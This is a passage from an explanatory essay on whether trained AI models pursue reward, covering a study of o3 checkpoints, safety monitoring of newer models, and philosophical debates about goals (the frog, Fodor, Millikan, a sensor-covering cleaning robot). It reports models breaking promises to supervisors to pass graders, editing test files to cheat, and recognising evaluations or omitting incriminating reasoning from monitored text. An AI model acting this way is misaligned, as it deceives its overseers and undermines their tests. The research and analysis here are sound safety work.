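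The gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed small throughout, so on questions of style, OpenAI's leadership influenced the checkpoints about as much as an invented European law did. This also suggests that the grader's influence really grew. The other explanation requires the influence of all three authorities to have fallen together, but the fictional law probably had little influence to begin with.

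A more serious alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint recalls the documents better while it works. All the checkpoints could state the implanted preferences when asked directly. But in the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned those preferences about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%. A model that never recalls the grader's preference during a task will show no gap, even if it would follow that preference when it did recall it.

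The researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly, and the average gap still grew. This check is weak because it discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the added tasks. A response also passed if it recalled only one of the two preferences. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader rewards single quotation marks, doesn't mention that leadership wants double ones, and uses single ones. Coding tasks may simply be more closely associated with graders than with executives. The researchers suggest testing the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is also closely associated with code, but they have not yet done so.

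### A promise to a supervisor

Few people care about quotation marks, so the study also used documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps the two criteria. The model then has to write code with a particular editing tool. To get the access rights it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

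| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint notes in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it cannot finish, and then whether the grader would pass that answer. It concludes that the unit tests would fail, makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, but the difference between the checkpoints also appeared in a second test, where a model must decide whether to falsify a regulatory report.

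The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make an honest model dishonest. Nearly all of the 78-point difference comes from the other condition, in which the model became honest because the documents said the grader rewards honesty. When only the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint kept breaking its promise about as often as before.

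On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading thousands of documents about honesty makes a model more honest in general, regardless of who wants it to be. That effect should be present in both conditions, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but it means neither rate shows how the model behaves with its ordinary beliefs.

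The late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader preferred honesty, so its behaviour does not fit a fixed goal of finishing tasks. It does not fit a fixed commitment to keeping promises either. The checkpoint gave up the task for the sake of expected reward, which comes close to meeting Turner's test for a reward optimizer. But Turner's prediction is weakest for systems that, like o3, were pretrained and then trained on a wide range of tasks.

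### Models with a known bias

The researchers tested whether the gap measures what it should by applying the method to models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had. The method therefore detected the direction of the change but gave a doubtful answer about the model's final preference. This is a reason to trust the trend in the o3 results more than the size of the gap at any one checkpoint.

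A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their rewards. Both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why the models became more sensitive to a grader's preferences in Python. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

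These two models learned from rewards that plainly favoured cheating. In the table of the robot's rooms, they correspond to taped sensors with automatic scoring, where the data count against the outcome goal. It is less clear whether the same was true of the o3 run. *Metagaming* is the researchers' term for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task as presented. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of earlier work on metagaming in this run, quotes that work as saying that successful cheating "remained very low" across the training environments. If the graders almost always rewarded what the developers wanted, the growing gap would mostly come from inductive bias. But Christiano's argument needs only small, frequent differences between reward and intention, many of which nobody would count as cheating. The published results do not distinguish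 between these explanations.

### Checkpoints without safety training

The o3 results come from partway through the model's training. Later safety training might have taught it to give more weight to its developers' wishes, and the study does not include the same measurement for the released o3. The study's figures for the original gpt-oss-120b show that a released model can also lean towards the grader, but the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model family.

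Safety training also has a grader. A reward-seeking model may learn that this grader rewards honesty and behave honestly wherever it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues expect such training to generalise poorly to situations without a grader, though their experiments do not test this.

### Reward as an end and reward as a means

A model might follow the grader because it values a high score, or because a high score protects some other goal of its own from further changes. The grader gap is the same in both cases, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition. The gap also doesn't distinguish between Redwood Research's kinds of fitness-seeker, or show whether the model has a goal at all or only a set of habits involving graders.

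In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model deciding how to fill in a survey writes that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which seems to suggest a goal limited to the current episode. But in the same passage the model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so it is hard to say exactly what its goal is.

The two motives would lead to different behavior if the grader lost its power over the model. A model that wants high scores might go on pleasing any grader it could find, while one that uses scores to protect another goal would have no reason to continue. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" of this kind, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training process inside a sealed environment. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers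 then never deploy it. A schemer should decline, because it wants to be deployed.

The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train against models that take it, the next model may learn not to trust such offers, or training may produce one that cares about being deployed, which is harder to detect. Models could also distrust synthetic documents. The researchers searched their study's responses for signs that a model doubted the implanted facts and found no clear case, but they are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models.

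### Grader awareness in newer models

Developers of more recent models mostly report how often a model thinks about being graded, which is easier to measure than whether it acts on the thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the term *oversight gaming* only for metagaming in which the model acts on its reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the card, notes that in one contrived scenario Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

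These figures come from an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. A fall in written metagaming could mean that the model thinks about graders less or that it mentions them less. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way because it so often recognised that it was being evaluated.

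Written reasoning was also a poor indicator of change in the o3 run. Højmark and colleagues compared two checkpoints whose grader gaps differed greatly. In tests where the prompt mentioned a grader, the checkpoints reasoned about it in 30% and 32% of transcripts.

Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes using natural language autoencoders to put the model's internal state into words. Unspoken grader awareness was common in some coding environments, especially those where the grader was easy to exploit. It usually seemed to be just a background belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to be acting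 to satisfy the grader.

The researchers then suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders while the model worked. The model's reward in those environments fell, so the pattern was affecting its behaviour. Most of the behaviour that changed was superficial, such as habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. The pattern was also less active in ordinary use than in training. When the researchers made the training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed considerably, but grader awareness fell only a little. Awareness of the grader therefore can't be the only cause of those habits.

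## A frog that snaps at black dots: is there a fact about the target?

If there is no fact about what a model aims at, no test can show whether it aims at a high score. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such a fact exists in a much simpler case, a frog catching flies.

A frog flicks out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, reported that a frog surrounded by motionless food will starve, but will leap at any small moving object, including a dangled scrap of meat. Some cells in the frog's optic nerve did not respond when the researchers moved a large photograph of its habitat, but did respond when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object. Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

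Suppose for simplicity that all the small dark moving things in the frog's habitat are flies. In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asks what the frog is snapping at when people say that it snaps at a fly. The brain state that triggers the snap could be about flies or about small dark moving things, and the snap would look the same. A frog that snaps at a passing pellet has made a mistake if the state is about flies, but not if it is about small dark moving things.

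### Underdetermined or indeterminate

The American philosopher W. V. Quine drew a distinction that applies to both the frog and the robot. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, the others are too, so pointing at more rabbits does not show which is meant.

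Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit their evidence equally well. This is called *underdetermination* when there is a fact about which theory is right but the evidence at hand does not settle it. The amount of dust in a closed box, for example, is underdetermined until someone opens the box. Quine thought that translation has a deeper problem, called *indeterminacy*. Someone who knew every physical fact about a speaker could still translate the speaker's word in rival ways, and there would be no fact about which translation was right. Whether a half-swept floor counts as clean may also be indeterminate, if nobody has ever decided how much dirt a clean floor can have.

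### Why the causes of a snap do not settle it

On the simplest theory, a brain state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. On this theory, that can't be a mistake. The paper caused the "cat" state, so the state is about cats or crumpled paper, and crumpled paper was there. The theory gives no reason to choose "cat" over "cat or paper", or "fly" over "fly or pellet", which philosophers call the *disjunction problem*.

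Fodor argues that natural selection doesn't settle whether the frog's target is flies or black dots. Frogs that ate flies had more offspring, but if all the dots are flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies, so natural selection favors neither. This is the same argument as the proof about U and V, with offspring in place of training loss. Fodor contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. Even if the zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, she selects them for their price because that is her aim, whereas natural selection has no aims.

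Developers have a purpose in mind when they train a robot, but that is a fact about the developers and doesn't show that the robot has the same goal. Zinnias don't aim to fetch a good price just because a grandmother grows them to sell.

The usual answer to Fodor is that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them contributes to survival. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this answer works for the heart but not for the frog. The frog could detect the fly because the fly was small, dark and moving, and the fly fed the frog because it was nutritious, so both properties contributed to the frog's survival.

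### How far out the target lies

Light travels from the fly to the frog's eye and forms an image there, which triggers the brain state. The state could be about any link in this chain. Fred Dretske illustrated the difficulty with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is also down, into the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

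In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state has a definite target only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that target. If it can, no fixed list of nearby signs could take the target's place. By this standard, a frog with one inborn way of finding flies has no definite target. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a fixed list of signs. Dretske later dropped the requirement, except for states whose content is supposed to explain behaviour.

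Learning also leads to a problem like the cleaning robot's. Suppose a pupil learns to recognise dogs from examples that are all dogs, and takes a fox for a dog the day after the last lesson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor objected that the pupil would have done the same with a fox during the lessons. So one could equally say that the pupil learned "dog or fox" and has made no mistake. The teacher meant dogs, but an explanation of how thoughts get their targets can't start from the teacher's thoughts. For the robot, the case that corresponds to the fox is a dirty room with a taped sensor.

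Under Fodor's own proposal, *asymmetric dependence*, the "dog" state is about dogs, since foxes set it off only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on setting it off even if foxes stopped.

By this test, the frog's target is dots. If all flies turned white, they would no longer trigger snaps, but dark pellets still would. If the frog instead stopped responding to small dark moving things, flies would stop triggering snaps too. The link between flies and snaps therefore depends on the link between dots and snaps, and not the reverse. But by the same test, the target could also be an image on the frog's own retina, because changing how dots look would break the link between dots and snaps without breaking the link between the old image and snaps. A creature that recognises things by sight, sound and smell avoids this result, but it may have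 no single link on which all the others depend.

### Food or dots

Ruth Millikan argues that what the state means depends on the parts of the animal that use it. The frog's prey-catching system has fed frogs only when there was food where the frog snapped, so on her theory the state means that there is food there. This holds even if most snaps miss, as long as the successful ones kept the system in existence.

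Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, addresses a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has followed the rule for addition, but they have also followed a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. Millikan's answer appeals to biological purpose, using the male hoverfly as an example. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two rules for the hoverfly. The *distal* rule is to catch any female it sees. The *proximal* rule is to turn in a direction that depends on how fast an image is moving across its retina. Following the proximal rule usually leads to a female, but wind can make it fail. The two rules closely resemble an outcome goal and a signal goal. Rats similarly avoid poison by never again eating what they ate before they fell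 ill, even if the food was harmless. The notes add that evolution also weeds out animals that don't follow the proximal rule, so biological purpose seems to support both rules.

One objection to Millikan is that a successful snap requires more than food. The fly must also be free of disease and no crow can be nearby, yet it is odd to say that the frog's state is about healthy flies in the absence of crows. Paul Pietroski invented a harder case about the kimu, colour-blind animals until a mutation makes some of them see red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the new state is about places with fewer snorf, and she accepts this implication, even though these kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag.

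Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. The target is therefore something small, dark and moving. Neander avoids making the image on the retina the target because the system responds to the image in order to respond to the moving thing, not the other way round. The theory still allows for mistakes, such as when a frog with damage to part of its brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Its main difficulty is explaining how any state could be about something that lies behind appearances, such as food value or the chemical make-up of water. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, also finds that a slightly different version of the theory, in which a state has the function of varying together with its target instead of responding to it, gives states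 different contents.

Other philosophers accept that the frog's target is indeterminate. David Papineau accepts this because frogs lack separate beliefs and desires like ours, and Daniel Dennett sees no problem with it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes why many people who may disagree about whether a neuron represents prey, a flying insect or a black dot are still reluctant to say that there is no answer. If there were none, many unconscious states in the human brain might also lack definite content, which would be awkward for cognitive science.

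We can also apply the theories to a robot. Suppose it has no camera, an inspector scores its work, and it starts sweeping whenever a lamp on the dust sensor turns red. The table shows what the state that starts the sweeping would be about under each theory.

| Theory | The frog's state | The robot's state |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske in 1986 | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |
| Asymmetric dependence | Dots, or an image in the eye | The red lamp, or a current in the robot's wiring |
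| Millikan | Food | Dirt |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Dirt, with the lamp as the means of responding to it |

The robot sweeps when the lamp is red whichever row is correct. Unless it has another source of information or another way to act, nothing it does could show whether its target is dirt or the lamp. A robot that can see the floor and cover the sensor could behave in ways that show which one is its target.

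### Three questions about a trained policy

The debate about the frog runs together several questions that can have different answers for a trained policy:

1. Do the training data fix the policy?
2. Does the policy's behaviour in every possible situation fix a goal?
3. Do all the physical facts fix a goal, including the policy's inner workings and the history of its training?

The equivalence of U and V shows only that the data leave open what the robot will do when the lamp doesn't match the state of the floor. But once training ends, the robot's weights are fixed, and they determine how it responds to any input. So there is a fact about what it would do in a dirty room with a green lamp, even if nobody ever puts it in one.

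Even if we knew everything the robot would do, we couldn't infer its goal without further assumptions. Every policy, including one that spins in circles, perfectly achieves a goal that gives 1 point for whatever action that policy picks and 0 for any other. A robot that sweeps dirty floors might want dirty floors and always choose the worst way of getting them. A robot that ignores a dirty floor while the lamp is green may want a green lamp, or it may want a clean floor and believe that a green lamp means the floor is clean.

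People exclude the silly readings by assuming that a goal is simpler than a list of everything the system does, and that the system mostly acts in ways that serve its goal. These assumptions can be useful. For example, the preference scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents predicted most choices between new pairs of objects, which a list of past choices could not have done. A robot that trusts the lamp is a more serious possibility than a perverse one, but the developers can test for it by letting the robot find out that the lamp is broken. Using documents to change o3's beliefs about its grader applies the same idea.

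### Three robots with the same training record

Suppose the training proposed earlier, with a lamp on the wall and covers behind glass, produces three robots with perfect scores. The developers then remove the glass and test the robots in rooms where the lamp's signal does not match the state of the floor.

| Situation | Floor robot | Lamp robot | Split robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty floor, red lamp (training) | Sweeps | Sweeps | Sweeps |
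| Clean floor, green lamp (training) | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Dirty floor, green lamp, robot starts near the door | Sweeps | Does nothing | Sweeps |
| Dirty floor, green lamp, robot starts far from the door | Sweeps | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Clean floor, red lamp, robot starts near the door | Does nothing | Covers the sensor | Does nothing |
| Clean floor, red lamp, robot starts far from the door | Does nothing | Covers the sensor | Covers the sensor |

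The floor robot and the lamp robot are cases of underdetermination. Their training scores don't show which is which, but the robots already differed during training, and four tests are enough to reveal the difference.

Even for the floor robot, the tests only partly settle what the goal is. The robot follows the floor when the lamp doesn't match the floor's condition, but it sees the floor through a camera, which is another signal. No robot can respond to dirt that doesn't affect any signal it receives. To find out whether the floor robot cares about the floor or the picture, the developers could offer it a photograph of a clean floor to hang in front of its lens. A robot that understands what the photograph would do should refuse it if it wants a clean floor and accept it if it wants the picture. The frog's retina raises the same problem, but the frog can't take such a test because it can't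 plan ahead.

The split robot is harder to describe. If one situation in a thousand is a disagreement case, and the robot starts near the door in half of these, then "wants a clean floor" and "wants a green lamp" each predict 99.95% of its behaviour. Poor eyesight might explain why it ignores distant dirt when the lamp is green, but not why it covers the sensor when the lamp is red, since a robot that wanted a clean floor and trusted the lamp would sweep.

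The robot's internal structure may settle whether it has a definite goal. If it plans with a separate reward model, the developers can inspect the values that model assigns. They might find high values for clean floors near the door and for green lamps elsewhere, which would be a strange but definite goal. A bare policy, which turns inputs directly into actions, has no reward model to inspect. It might contain two sets of habits and something that switches between them, or no division that corresponds to a goal. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different proxies, so even a trained system with a part that estimates reward need not have one goal throughout. There may be no fact about which goal a robot like this has, though its mixed behaviour doesn't prove that.

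A lopsided split brings back the disjunction problem. Imagine 1,000 disagreement cases in which the robot follows the floor 950 times and the lamp 50 times. It may want a clean floor and make 50 mistakes, or it may want a clean floor except in those 50 cases. It could even want a green lamp and make 950 mistakes. Simplicity barely helps, since all three descriptions need the same list of 50 cases. Assuming that the robot usually gets what it wants excludes the last description but does not separate the other two. More tests might separate them. If glare from a window was present in all 50 cases, and the robot moves to get a better view whenever it can, those cases are better described as mistakes.

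For a developer deciding whether to use the robot, the list of 50 cases matters more than the word. Attributing a goal to a policy is useful mainly because it helps the developer predict what the policy will do in cases nobody has tried. If the policy has no definite goal, the developer can't make that prediction, and the lack of a goal doesn't make the policy safer.

### What the history of training adds

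Several supporters of selection-based theories count learning as a kind of selection. On their view, the history of a robot's training is one more physical fact that might help determine its goal.

Suppose that, in the original 100 rooms, an inspector who looks at the floor rewards one robot, while the dust sensor's reading sets the reward for another. Both robots receive the same rewards in the same order. If they start from the same random weights, they also finish with the same weights.

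The robots' histories still differ. The sensor's reading had no effect on the inspector's rewards, so for the first robot it was a side effect, like the noise of the heart, and training selected that robot for clean floors. For the other robot, the clean floor produced the reading and the reading produced the reward, so both contributed to the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar chain in an antelope. A gene lets the antelope's blood take up more oxygen, so the antelope can climb higher, find better pasture and leave more young. Every step helped the gene to spread, and the history alone doesn't determine which step is the gene's function.

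Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, identifies a part's specific function with its most immediate effect, at the level of detail where it counts as a single part. The heart's function is to pump, and the function of thirst is to get water into the body, although both also serve survival. By this rule, the robot's function would be to clean the floor rather than to produce the reading, because cleaning comes earlier in the causal chain. At a finer level of detail, the function might be something more immediate, such as moving a brush.

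If both sensors are taped over, the robots do the same thing, because they have the same weights. Yet on a theory based on history, this may be a clear mistake for one robot and an open question for the other. Critics press the point with a more extreme case, Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that forms by chance. He has no history, so on these theories he has no beliefs, although he talks like the original. Supporters answer that he could seem to have beliefs without having them, just as a liquid could look like water without being water. Whoever is right, the weights are enough to predict what a robot will do, and its history matters only for whether to call the result an error.

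### A dictionary that makes every answer true

The vault's reporter was supposed to translate the predictor's internal state into human words, but it takes little for such a translation to be "true". In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its words. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. If the network has enough distinct parts to assign to the words, training could find an interpretation that makes all the labels true, with "diamond" standing for any part that fits the labels.

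Suppose the predictor's state consists of three yes-or-no variables, and people have labelled five of the eight possible states. A dictionary specifies in which of the eight states the sentence "the diamond is in the room" is true. The labels fix five entries and leave three open, so 2³ = 8 dictionaries agree with all five labels. With ten variables and the same number of labels, 2¹⁰¹⁹ dictionaries do.

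Even the labellers' mistakes become true under a suitable dictionary. If they mistook the thief's fake for the diamond, the dictionary can define "diamond" to include good fakes. This is how crumpled paper came to count as a correct sighting of a cat. A human simulator can therefore also pass as a translator, since all its answers are true if "diamond" means "what a person would take for a diamond".

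Most of these dictionaries are absurd, and there are several ways to exclude them. The most obvious is to prefer simpler dictionaries, because one that lists hundreds of unrelated states under "diamond" is longer than one that points to a single variable. But a dictionary that defines "diamond" as "what a person would take for a diamond" may also be short if the predictor already represents what people believe.

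Another way is to look at causal role. Whatever stands for the diamond should interact with the rest of the predictor's computation as a diamond interacts with a room, for example by disappearing when a thief carries it off. Evidence of this kind might even help with Quine's rabbit. A contributor to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog, suggests checking whether the visual system registers a penny as one thing or as two attached halves. But causal role has limits, because different things can behave in the same way. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a simple electrical circuit, so we can't tell from the equation alone which of them a network is modelling. Researchers could get further by following the network through training and noting which examples first gave rise to each variable.

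The remaining reply is Papineau's view that a signal's meaning depends on what its user does with it. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain alarm call, which is the right response to an eagle, so the call means "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes often set it off. In general, a state represents whatever condition makes the behaviour it causes achieve the user's purpose.

That excludes a dictionary in which "diamond" means "egg", because nothing in the vault uses the state as a sign of eggs, but it does not exclude the human simulator's dictionary. If the purpose of the vault's search program is to keep the diamond safe, the reporter's "yes" should mean that the diamond is there. If its purpose is to get high ratings from people who watch the clips, "yes" should mean that the diamond will appear to be there. The appeal to use therefore depends on the search program's purpose, and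 the program's training record fits both purposes whenever the ratings are right.
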